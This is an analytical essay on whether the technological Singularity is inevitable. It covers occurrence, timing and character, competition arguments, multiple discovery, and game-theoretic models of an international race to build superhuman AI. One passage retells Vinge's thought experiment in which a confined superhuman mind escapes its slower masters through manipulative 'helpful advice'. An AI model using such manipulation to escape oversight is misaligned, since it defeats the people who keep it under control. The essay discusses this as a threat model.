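# Will the Singularity come whatever people do? Arguments about its inevitability, its timing and the effects of inaction

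## What is claimed, and where the claim comes from

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition that would begin when people create an intelligence greater than their own. In the usual account, that intelligence then takes over from people in making progress, and does so much faster. Writers have disagreed since the 1990s about whether anyone can prevent this. Some who think the Singularity is inevitable still think it is a mistake to ignore it, because what people do beforehand may affect when it comes and what the world is like afterward.

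A few short messages exchanged on the Extropians mailing list in April 1999 contain most of the disagreement. The list was a forum for people who hoped technology would extend human life and ability far beyond their present limits.

### Burkhead's question

In *LIST: Singularitarians*, posted on 5 April, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) announced a separate list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He wanted members who could offer time, brains, influence or money. The charter ruled out debating whether a given future was desirable in principle. Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI).

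Two days later Lyle Burkhead, a regular on the older list, asked whether the Singularity was inevitable, that is, whether it would happen "regardless of what any particular person does or does not do". After people replied, Burkhead explained the worry behind the question, which was that if the Singularity was going to happen anyway, it would make more sense to spend time and money on things that depend on what one does.

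Dan Clemmensen (1999), in *Re: LIST: Singularitarians*, replied on 9 April that "The Singularity is inevitable, but its timing is not." Clemmensen thought that people who can bring it forward should do so, for several reasons. It will do little for anyone who dies before it, and that might include Burkhead. It is also very likely in a race with some catastrophe, whether a war or plague on Earth or a comet or gamma-ray burst from space. And people may be able to influence its course and ease the transition, though Clemmensen doubted this and wanted deeper thinking about it. If there are good and bad Singularities, and people can influence which one they get, then doing so is "the last and most important job for humanity".

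These reasons partly conflict. If a plague could kill everyone first, the Singularity is at most inevitable on the condition that nothing does, and each year of delay adds to the risk. Yudkowsky (1999), answering Burkhead's first question a day earlier, had made that condition explicit. Yudkowsky called the Singularity "absolutely contingent", since self-copying machines could eat the planet and prevent it, but expected it to come eventually unless every human being was dead. Without it, Yudkowsky expected that someone would eventually destroy the world, and saw no realistic stable state other than these two outcomes.

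In March of the same year, Burkhead (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, had quoted two of Yudkowsky's guesses. Yudkowsky's "most realistic" date for an AI that rises far above human level by improving itself was 2020, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. On those figures, the war would come before the AI. Neither event happened on time, and nothing in the messages supports the numbers, but they show why someone who believed the Singularity would eventually arrive could still treat speed as urgent.

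Other members argued over the word "inevitable". One, who signed as Dan, granted that nuclear war could end human life but still called some kind of Singularity, perhaps by another species, totally inevitable. Jason Spencer (1999) answered that this might be true of the universe at large, but that on Earth a high likelihood is not the same as inevitability. Spencer was right to press the point, because a Singularity in another galaxy gives people on Earth no reason to act or to refrain from acting.

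Burkhead's own phrase is weaker than any of these. An event can be independent of any particular person and still depend on what people do together, as an election depends on its voters even though one voter seldom decides it. So even a proof that no single person can stop the Singularity would leave open whether a government could, or all governments acting at once.

Burkhead's question was about other people's motives, and it was a fair one to put to a group that was asking for money. Burkhead was not a believer looking for an excuse to do nothing, and had told Yudkowsky on 4 April that the process need not be a runaway one and "will proceed at its own pace". In November Burkhead (1999), in *Re: No Singularity?*, forecast changes as large as anyone's, including a great extinction and an end to the necessity of ageing, but saw no discontinuity in them on close inspection.

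### Occurrence, timing and character

Clemmensen could answer Burkhead because "it's going to happen anyway" combines three claims, about whether the transition happens, when it happens, and what its character is. Character here means what the world is like during and after the transition, who gains from it, and whether human beings survive it. Clemmensen took occurrence as fixed, timing as open, and character as probably beyond anyone's influence.

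Other people combined the claims differently. In January 1999 Chris Wolcomb sorted the list's members into four groups, according to whether they thought the Singularity was inevitable and whether they wanted it soon, late or never. Wolcomb regarded it as a direct assault on personal freedom, in which people like Wolcomb would be assimilated or eliminated, but did not treat it as inevitable and proposed an "Anti-Singularity Party" to stop it.

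One could also treat only the timing as fixed. On this view, steady improvement in computer hardware sets the earliest date at which a superhuman machine could be built, and no one can do much to change that date. Whether anyone then builds the machine, and what it does, might still be undecided. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) came close to this view in one passage of *Technological Singularity*, where he estimated a range of dates from the hardware trend but conceded that the Singularity might never happen if certain philosophers' arguments against machine minds were sound.

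People who say they doubt the Singularity often doubt only its date. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) asks sceptics about radical technologies in general whether they doubt that a technology can ever be developed, even in ten thousand years, or only that it can be developed soon, say within fifty. A critic who expects superhuman machines in 2300 accepts the enthusiasts' main claim but disagrees about the date.

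The three claims affect one another. A later date leaves more time for a catastrophe, which makes the transition less likely. Timing may also affect the transition's character, if learning how to make it go well takes years. In that case Clemmensen's reasons conflict, because the people now dying are a reason to hurry and the chance of a bad Singularity is a reason to prepare first. Clemmensen could set this conflict aside only by doubting that preparation would help.

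Anders Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Singularity: Just Say No!*, questioned the terms of the debate. He asked where Wolcomb's scheme left people who did not believe the Singularity was inevitable and had no view on whether they wanted it. He joked about a shop of technological determinism (the view that technology develops along a course that people's choices hardly alter) in which every history on sale comes with a Singularity. His serious complaint was that members had turned a complex process into a single indivisible thing and then treated the most conspicuous possibility as a certainty, even though studying a trend is one way people come to work against it.

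### How the word got its meanings

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a turn in human history is in Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about the accelerating advance of technology, which gave the impression that history was nearing "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. It is unclear from Ulam's sentence which of them chose the word. Both would have known that, in mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. In Ulam's account, they discussed technology in general and did not mention intelligent machines.

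The term had an older and rather different use in physics. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts how the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", such as when a rock loosened by frost rests on a mountainside and an imperceptible push decides which of two valleys it falls into. Maxwell argued that prediction fails at such points. But a very small act also has a very large effect there, which is the opposite of what "inevitable" suggests.

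I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, introduced machines into the claim. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave an argument that most later writers repeat. Its steps are as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
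2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. A better designer than they are can therefore design a machine better than that one.
5. The improved machine can do the same again, and so can its successors. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

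Good did not spell out the point about the first machine's human designers, but the argument needs it, because without it a machine might beat every human engineer and still be unable to improve on itself. The argument's last step is weaker. Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", but the premises establish only that some improvement is possible at the next step, not how large it is or how long it takes. If each generation of machines improves on the one before by 10 per cent, growth has no ceiling, but if the gains start at 10 per cent and halve each generation, the total improvement never exceeds about a fifth. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that in mathematical models of growth even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Good's conclusion then depends on whether returns to machine design do increase,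 and he offered no evidence on that.

The argument also does not address inevitability. It assumes that an ultraintelligent machine already exists and includes no reason to think that anyone will build one. Good separately judged it more probable than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century, but no one did.

Writers who quote Good often leave out his views on the timing and character of an ultraintelligent machine. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the "early construction" of one. The writer James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, explains that Good thought humanity faced problems, including the nuclear arms race, that only better thinking could solve. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to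 tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes that writers usually omit this condition, as Sandberg's overview does when it quotes the passage. With the condition included, Good's position is close to Clemmensen's, but with more worry about what kind of machine arrives. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

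Vinge popularized the term "Singularity" in a paper for a 1993 symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He argued that the coming change would be caused by technology creating entities with greater-than-human intelligence, which could happen in four ways. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could do so together with their users, interfaces could join people to machines so closely that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain. Having several routes was one reason Vinge was confident, since an obstacle on one need not block the others.

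Vinge used an analogy to explain why he expected a break with the past. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while human beings can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speeds might surpass us as much as we surpass animals. Vinge distinguished this from what von Neumann seems to have had in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

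In the abstract of the original version, which a medical-imaging website reproduces as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge separated the question of whether people can avoid the Singularity from whether they can guide it and survive. He argued that they cannot avoid it because of competition.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and the debate then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks in September, about seven months before Burkhead's question. By then Vinge (1998) had reduced the claim to two sentences in *Singularity: Vinge responds*. He wrote that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for some years, and that progress after that would be harder to understand than past advances. This is a much weaker claim than inevitability,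 because it calls the outcome only plausible and allows that progress may stop first.

### Which meaning

So many people took up the word that it stopped having one meaning. Bostrom separated three meanings in 1998, and Sandberg, who credits that work, still found them to be the main groups a decade later: very fast technological change, the arrival of superintelligence (an intelligence far beyond the best human minds at nearly all mental work), and a horizon past which nobody can predict. Sandberg's full list of nine also includes a shift to a new form of social organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and the point at which growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down. Another entry, infinite progress in a finite time, has few if any defenders, although some critics dismiss the whole subject as if everyone believed in it. Vinge did not. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*,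 Vinge's mathematical analogy is to a place where some regularity breaks down, and nothing there has to become infinite. The philosopher David Chalmers observes in *The Singularity* (2010) that many people now use the word for Good's intelligence explosion.

The choice among these meanings affects what "inevitable" can mean. If the Singularity is just fast technological change, it has arguably begun, and there is no point in asking whether it will occur. If it is defined as a state about which nothing can be known beforehand, then nobody has grounds for trying to improve it, and Burkhead's doubt needs no further argument. Only the meaning centred on superintelligence leaves room for dispute about whether the Singularity will occur, when, and what it will be like. From here on, "Singularity" will therefore have Vinge's sense, the transition that follows the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.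 That transition might be an intelligence explosion, but it might also be slow, and it might spread through a whole economy instead of starting with one machine or a small group. Sandberg draws these distinctions, and they greatly affect how much anyone could do about the transition.

### Four positions

Vinge is the main source for the view that nobody can prevent the Singularity. He argues that rivals will always want the advantage that the next advance in automation brings.

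A second group expects the transition but holds that people decide what kind it will be. It includes Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who wrote *The Singularitarian Principles* (1999) for those who meant to work towards the transition. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky helped to found, said it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur and wanted to make its consequences good. Its staff reasoned that if the outcome were settled in advance, there would be "no point in trying to intervene". Vinge partly belongs to this group too, since he allowed that people are free to set the initial conditions.

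Wolcomb's party of 1999 expressed an early and rather belligerent version of the view that societies can refuse the Singularity, or at least delay it for a very long time.

Burkhead is among those who expect a long series of changes, some of them enormous, each growing out of the one before, rather than a single transition.

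## The case that competition makes it unavoidable

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took only a few sentences to argue that nobody can prevent the Singularity, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." In the preceding paragraph, he considered reasons it might not be possible. Single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers thought, which could leave the computers of the day ten billion times short of a brain. In that scenario, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further progress, and no machine would ever "wake up".

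The reasoning behind that sentence runs as follows.

1. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it an advantage over rivals. The advantage may be economic, military or, Vinge adds, "even artistic".
2. A country that forbids an advance, by law or by custom, gives up the advantage but does not stop its rivals from taking it.
3. So a ban affects who gets the advance first, and the advance happens anyway.
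4. The same is true of the next advance, and of the one after that.
5. If a series of such advances leads to superhuman intelligence, someone will eventually get there.

This argument does not require anyone to want the Singularity. A bank wants faster trades and an army wants better targeting, so each improves its technology for its own reasons. Warnings about where these improvements lead do little to weaken those reasons, which is why the argument has lasted. But it also depends on every advance, including the last, giving its builder an advantage. If the final advance is as likely to ruin its builder as to enrich it, the first premise may fail at the step that would bring about the Singularity.

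Vinge used the same reasoning against attempts to make superhuman machines safe by building rules into them. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. On this view, competition makes the Singularity happen and also partly determines what it will be like.

Vinge claimed that progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it", because a ban lets "someone else" get there first. But he does not say who that would be if every government banned the work. It would have to be either a government that cheated or a private group that escaped all of them. A private group would have to hide a very large project from every state, so the argument is more plausible if governments cheat. Whether they would cheat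 depends on what each expects the others to do.

### Competition as a kind of selection

Vinge's position is a form of technological determinism, a phrase scholars mostly use to dismiss other people's views. The phrase covers two claims, and a person can hold either without the other. The first is that people's choices hardly alter the course of technology, and the second is that technology shapes the societies that use it.

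In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller adopts the label "technodeterminist" on the basis of the second claim. Rice needs shared irrigation and a larger group to run it, while wheat suits family farms. Cultures that farmed with ploughs valued physical strength more than cultures that farmed with hoes, and Keller links this to how patriarchal they became. None of this implies that anyone had to adopt the plough. Vinge's argument depends on the first claim, which in this case would mean that people would have adopted the plough sooner or later, whatever they thought of it.

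Social constructivists, the usual opponents of determinism, hold that a technology is shaped by the interests, habits and institutions of the people around it. The two schools may disagree less than they seem to, because they tend to work at different scales. A historian who follows one design through one firm finds many decisions that could have gone another way. Someone who compares continents over thousands of years finds that farming, metalworking and writing appeared repeatedly. Both findings can be correct. The long view suits the Singularity if it spreads slowly through a whole economy. If it depends instead on what a single project does in a single year, the long-run patterns that determinists cite may be of very little use in understanding it.

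A large-scale regularity still needs a cause, and the most developed proposal is military–economic adaptationism, a theory that describes a process much like natural selection. A state that adopts a better weapon or a more productive way of farming can conquer, outgrow or outbid neighbours that do not. The neighbours then copy it, or they lose land, people and trade. After enough rounds, only societies with the technologies that bring wealth and power remain, whether or not anyone preferred that result. Vinge's argument applies this mechanism to automation.

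The mechanism works only if the technology adds a good deal to wealth or power, and if rivals are close enough and hostile enough that those who refuse it lose out. It also takes time. Keller points out that the Amish still exist, despite all the incentives of the modern world, and suspects that in a feudal age someone would have conquered them. They live inside a state that defends them, so they can refuse technologies that the state could not. Buyers' tastes, religious rules and laws also affect which technologies survive. Where those pressures are stronger than military and economic ones, the result looks like what the constructivists describe.

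So the theory supports the claim that societies will adopt powerful technologies for as long as they compete, but it does not establish that they must keep competing. It also fits the Singularity somewhat awkwardly, because selection explains the results of many contests, in which losers drop out and others imitate the winners. The Singularity may happen only once, and it might leave no winner to imitate.

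### The tree of technologies

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, extend the argument from automation to the whole history of technology. The three run Mechanize, a company working towards the outcome they predict: AI that can do every human job. They end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply and "help accelerate the inevitable". Their stake in that outcome is a reason to look closely at where the evidence is thin, though it does not make the argument wrong.

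They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever choices people make now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Any barriers people put in its way only delay it. In the terms used earlier, they treat occurrence as fixed and timing as adjustable. They also leave little room for choice over character, since they expect things to happen "in roughly the same way".

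Keller replies that much of the water never reaches the valley floor. Some of it sits in lakes and glaciers miles above the sea, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The route also matters. In Keller's view, Britain's colonies were all going to become independent because the empire cost too much to run, but Canada and Australia did so through a slow and orderly withdrawal of power, while in India hundreds of thousands died. The metaphor proves nothing either way, but Keller's use of it shows that the phrase "only delay" can mislead, because for everyone now alive a delay of several centuries would have the same effect as a refusal.

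The essay's first argument is that technologies depend on earlier ones. Nobody could invent the telescope before people knew how to grind lenses, or electric lighting before they could generate electricity. This is true, and it restricts the order in which inventions can appear, but it does not show that an invention follows soon after its prerequisites, or that it follows at all. European craftsmen were making lenses for spectacles by about 1300, but the telescope did not appear until 1608.

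Barnett and colleagues say that technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible. Their example from AI is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, is a counterexample. In a passage reprinted on the website (Roughly) Daily, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, cites the historian Joan Bromberg's finding that the maser's ingredients were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Potter suspects that waits of this length are common. The wait for GPT-4 may have been shorter because several rich companies were already looking for ways to use more computing power by 2020, while nobody had been looking for a maser.

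The essay's last step is to apply its argument about technology in general to the automation of all work. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI will replace workers, though some people hope it will only assist them. They compare giving a human cleaner better tools, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, with building a robot that does the whole job. However good the tools are, every room still needs a person, while a factory can make a thousand robots for a thousand rooms. They think the same holds for virtually every job, so firms that replace workers will beat firms that equip them, and any country that declines to adopt AI will fall far behind. This adds to Vinge's competitive argument a reason to expect full automation.

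This is a good reason wherever labour is the bottleneck and buyers care only about the result, but a weaker one for work that people want a person to do. Full automation is also not quite the Singularity, since a machine could do every job as well as a person without being more intelligent than one. But the gap is fairly small, because research and engineering are jobs too, and machines that could do them at scale could begin the process Good described.

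The essay also holds that full automation is desirable because it would bring abundance and medical cures. That automation is desirable does not follow from its being inevitable. Keller expects technology to shape society at least as strongly as Barnett and colleagues do, but concludes that governments no longer dependent on their citizens' labour would have less reason to treat them well.

### How often people invent the same thing twice

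The essay's strongest evidence is discoveries that several people made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, without knowing of each other's work, found the method of making aluminium that industry still uses. On 14 February 1876 a lawyer for Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone, and on the same day a lawyer for Elisha Gray filed a notice of a nearly identical design. The patent office recorded Bell's papers as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth.

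Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who considered multiple discovery the normal pattern in science and thought that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and when enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The essay leaves out the second condition. Attention depends partly on what a society needs and what it pays for. A government can reduce it by withdrawing funding from a field or making work in it illegal, so Merton's hypothesis does not imply that a government's attempt to prevent a discovery must fail.

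In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries that more than one person had made independently, but their list cannot give a rate because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that try to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk of being beaten over a whole project would be about 2.5 per cent. A study of structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein model before publication, found that 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first imply a far lower rate, about 0.02 per cent.

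Clancy then asks how long the world would wait for an idea if its first discoverer gave up. If someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it in any given year, the chance that nobody does so for 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. On these figures, most ideas are not inevitable on any timescale that matters to the people waiting for them. But important problems attract more people, and if the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance of a 20-year wait falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the broad course of scientific and technical knowledge is robust, but its details are not.

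Potter's count of major inventions supports the claim about the trunk. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, he examined about 190 historic inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and found that other people had been working on the same thing in 105 cases, or 55 per cent. Some of these parallel efforts were only workable descriptions, such as Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a transistor that nobody could have built with the materials of the time. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. The rate varied little between kinds of invention, and Potter saw no clear change in it over time. Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, saying that surveys show almost all significant new technologies were invented simultaneously or nearly simultaneously. Potter's figures are much lower, even though he counted generously.

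Many people are clearly trying to build superhuman AI. According to Clancy, the fragile discoveries are those whose importance nobody sees until afterwards, and people already see the importance of this one. So it seems reasonable to think that if one laboratory had never existed, another would have done much the same work within a few years.

This still falls short of what the essay needs. Potter's list contains only inventions that somebody made, so it cannot show how many feasible ones people missed or turned down. More importantly, Gray's telephone shows only that the world did not depend on Bell, not what would have happened if the United States and every other country had decided against telephones. Multiple discovery is good evidence on Burkhead's original question, about what "any particular person" does, but poor evidence on whether people acting together can refuse a technology.

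### Societies that developed apart

Comparisons between whole societies should be more informative, since a society can make collective choices that an inventor cannot. Barnett and colleagues point to the Aztecs and the Spanish, whose ancestors had been separated for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519. Both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on rectangular grids around public squares, used currency and built stone monuments. Both had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues add that both used zero, but Spain had not invented it. The idea reached Europe from India through the Arab world, so the independent inventors were India and Mesoamerica, which is still a case of convergence.

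A list of similarities between the Spanish and the Aztecs means little without a list of their differences. Spain had ocean-going ships and governed territory across the Atlantic, while Aztec power did not extend beyond its own region. The Spanish also had a greater capacity for organised violence. The Aztec capital fell two years after Cortés arrived. A determinist can say that the Aztecs would have built such ships themselves given a few more centuries. Perhaps they would have, but the conquest made it impossible to find out, and the delay mattered far more to the Aztecs than any eventual convergence. The conquest fits the theory of competitive selection very well, but it is much weaker evidence that separate societies develop the same way on their own.

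Movable type is a more instructive case. Printers in China had it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg introduced it in Europe. But Chinese printers needed type for thousands of characters and European printers needed only a few dozen letters, so the technique spread much faster in Europe and changed society there far more. The essay would predict that two societies would come up with the same invention, but not that its effects would be so different. If superhuman machines are like movable type in this respect, their arrival could be much easier to foresee than their consequences.

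Accidents can send history down different paths without anyone steering it. Nobody chose the Chinese script with printing in mind, for example. Critics of determinism sometimes conclude too quickly that because things could have gone differently, people could have decided how they went.

Those critics also argue that small delays and obstacles, repeated across thousands of inventions, should make separate histories drift apart. Clancy describes two cases where this could be observed. When the First World War divided the world's scientists, the share of citations going to work from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and the titles of the two sides' papers had less in common each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed areas of probability and geometry that Americans largely neglected. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when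 contact with Soviet colleagues opened up what he called "a whole new world".

Over the same decades, however, the United States and the Soviet Union both built hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles. Spying explains some of that, but military and economic selection would also produce this pattern. The two sides converged where lacking a technology would have put one of them at a serious disadvantage, and diverged where it gave no great advantage. In the advantage it would give, superhuman AI seems much closer to a missile than to a branch of geometry. On this evidence, Vinge's argument depends on rivalry, and on whether rivals would keep going even when they feared the result.

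### What fear does to a race

A simple game makes it easier to see what Vinge's claim requires. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build a superhuman machine. The numbers are only illustrative, and measure how much a country values each outcome. If both hold back, each gets 60. If one builds alone, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 40. From A's side, the payoffs are these:

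| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60 | 0 |
| A builds | 100 | 40 |

Whatever B does, A does better by building, getting 100 rather than 60 if B doesn't build and 40 rather than 0 if B does. B is in the same position, so both build and get 40 each, although they would have got 60 each if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it matches Vinge's argument quite closely. If A alone passes a law against the machine, A's payoff drops from 40 to 0 and B builds the machine anyway.

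So far nobody in the game is afraid of anything. Now suppose that any building, whether by one country or by both, brings a chance *q* of a disaster worth −100 to each of them, in place of the payoffs above. A country that builds alone can then expect 100(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 100 − 200*q*. The other entries change in the same way:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60 | −100*q* |
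| A builds | 100 − 200*q* | 40 − 140*q* |

If B holds back, A now does better to hold back too when 60 is greater than 100 − 200*q*, which means when *q* is above 0.2. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither country gains by abandoning it alone. But if A expects B to build, A should still build, because 40 − 140*q* is greater than −100*q* for any *q* below 1. The disaster threatens A in either case, and building at least gives A a share of the benefits if the disaster does not come. With *q* at 0.5, each country expects 60 from mutual restraint and −30 from a race, but a country that is sure its rival will build still does better to race, because it expects −50 if it stays out.

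Vinge was therefore right that frightened governments might carry on, but he treated this as certain. Once both sides are frightened enough, the game has two stable outcomes, and which of them occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A does better to hold back too when *p* is greater than (1 − *q*)/(4*q*). Each country therefore needs less confidence in the other as their fear of the machine grows. When *q* is 0.25, A must be more than 75 per cent confident that B will hold back, but when *q* is 0.5, anything above 25 per cent is enough.

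The outcome depends on how large each government believes the danger to be, and governments may well disagree. A government that puts *q* at 0.05 expects 90 from building alone and will build whatever its rival does. The rival, knowing this, has reason to build too, even if it puts the danger at 0.5. Vinge chose universal fear as the extreme case, to show that nothing could stop progress. In the game, however, progress is easiest to stop when every government is afraid, and harder to stop when only some are.

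Verification can partly replace trust. Suppose the two countries have agreed to hold back, and there is a probability *d* that inspectors discover a secret project early enough for the other side to start its own and draw level. With no risk of disaster, cheating is worth 100(1 − *d*) + 40*d*, which is less than 60 if *d* is above two-thirds. If *q* is 0.1, a detection rate of about 37 per cent is enough. Neither country has to believe in the other's good intentions, but inspectors need real access, and each country must be able to catch up quickly once it learns that the other has cheated.

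These results depend on the payoffs, and some of the assumptions favour restraint. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* argues that competition will become acute as the returns to advanced AI grow more tangible and lucrative. If the prize for building alone rises from 100 to 300, mutual restraint is stable only when *q* is above 0.6. Restraint is also harder to maintain with more players. If ten rivals each have an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping their word, the chance that all of them do is about 60 per cent.

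The game also assumes that a second project adds no danger, which favours building. But a race might tempt both sides to cut corners. Suppose the risk is 0.25 when one country builds and 0.5 when both do. If its rival builds, a country then gets −25 by holding back and −30 by building too. If its rival holds back, it gets 60 by also holding back and 50 by building. In this case each country does best to hold back whatever the other does, so Vinge's argument fails. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the game cannot be used to tell which of these situations the world is in.

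The game is also simpler than Vinge's argument because it treats building the machine as a single yes-or-no choice for each country. Vinge described a long series of advances in automation, each worth having for its own sake, and most of them would look like ordinary business to an inspector. Countries that wanted to hold back together would first have to agree on which advance counts as building the machine, and then be able to tell when someone was about to make it.

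## The case that it will come but people decide what kind

Vinge argued that competition makes the Singularity inevitable, but he did not conclude that people might as well wait. He wrote that "we are the initiators" and that people are free to set the initial conditions, so that things happen in ways "less inimical than others". He compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which a very small nudge can start, and admitted that the right nudge may not be clear.

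Vinge's comparison to an avalanche doesn't quite suit his purpose. Whoever sets off an avalanche decides when it falls, but the slope mostly determines where it goes. That is closer to Clemmensen's doubt that anyone can influence the Singularity's course. Maxwell's rock, poised above two valleys, would have suited Vinge's purpose better.

### Vinge's own candidate

Vinge wanted people to act before the transition because he expected attempts at control to fail afterwards. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could think for ten years in about five minutes of the masters' time, and Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that happened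 to set them free. The argument assumes that the masters act on the advice, and that fast thinking makes up for limited access to the outside world.

The speed of change is another reason to act early. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which a century of new ideas and inventions, from penicillin to the atomic bomb, arrives in a decade. Governments took 23 years after the first atomic bombs to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and at ten times the pace they would have a little over two years.

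The nudge Vinge had in mind was intelligence amplification, the use of computers, networks and interfaces to make people more intelligent. He thought this was probably an easier route than AI alone, because engineers could build on human minds without first working out what a mind is. His suggested projects included office networks that would make a group more capable than its members and direct links between nerves and computer chips. He also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a person and a computer. Organisers later held such tournaments, and for some years the teams beat computers playing alone, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. If other kinds of work follow the same pattern, amplification may only be a stage on the way to machines that do not need people.

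Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer, but he could not. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also have an evolved tendency to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from nothing might be more benign than an enhanced person. Vinge was sure only that people should consider such projects, which might give them more options.

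### A natural event

*The Singularitarian Principles*, in the January 2000 version that Yudkowsky revised in April 2001, defines the Singularity as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". Here, "natural" means that it happens because people make it happen. Something that would happen whatever people did would be destiny, and Yudkowsky thought the Singularity was not destiny. A Singularitarian is therefore someone who acts to make the Singularity more likely, rather than someone who only believes that it will come.

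In the same document, Yudkowsky nevertheless argues that the Singularity is close to inevitable. He wrote that if humanity survives the next thousand years, someone will eventually build an AI or re-engineer a human brain, whatever safeguards are in place. Someone could also build a superweapon, probably with nanotechnology. People therefore "can only choose which will come first", the superintelligence or the weapon. Because a superintelligence, unlike a weapon, can have a conscience, Yudkowsky concluded that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. He later abandoned this view in favour of a halt.

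Here, people mainly choose the order of two events. Yudkowsky cared less at that time about which kind of superintelligence they would get. He thought creating one might still be a goal that everyone could share even if every superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, since dying for something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. Few people would accept that, but the argument about order does not depend on it.

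Yudkowsky gave two more arguments for the long-run claim, but neither adds much. He wrote that even evolution would produce superintelligence within a million years. But natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and most lineages have done well without much intelligence. He also argued that if a species could keep human-level minds forever, some earlier species would have done so and spread across the universe, including to Earth. But a superintelligence ought to spread as well, and nobody has seen one. Yudkowsky conceded that he could think of no outcome for an intelligent species that was consistent with the lack of any sign of alien life.

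### What "sooner or later" requires

The thousand-year argument is about hazard rates, where a hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A small hazard that lasts long enough makes the event nearly certain. If the hazard is *h* every year, the chance that the event has still not happened after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 1 per cent a year, that is 37 per cent after 100 years and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

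But if the hazard shrinks, the event may never happen. Suppose the hazard starts at 2 per cent, twice as high as before, but falls by a twentieth each year. The yearly hazards then add up to only 0.4 over all future time, which leaves about a 67 per cent chance that the event never happens. The table compares four cases, using invented numbers.

| Yearly hazard | Not yet after 100 years | Not yet after 1,000 years | Never |
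|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| Starts at 2%, falls by 5% of itself each year | 67% | 67% | 67% |
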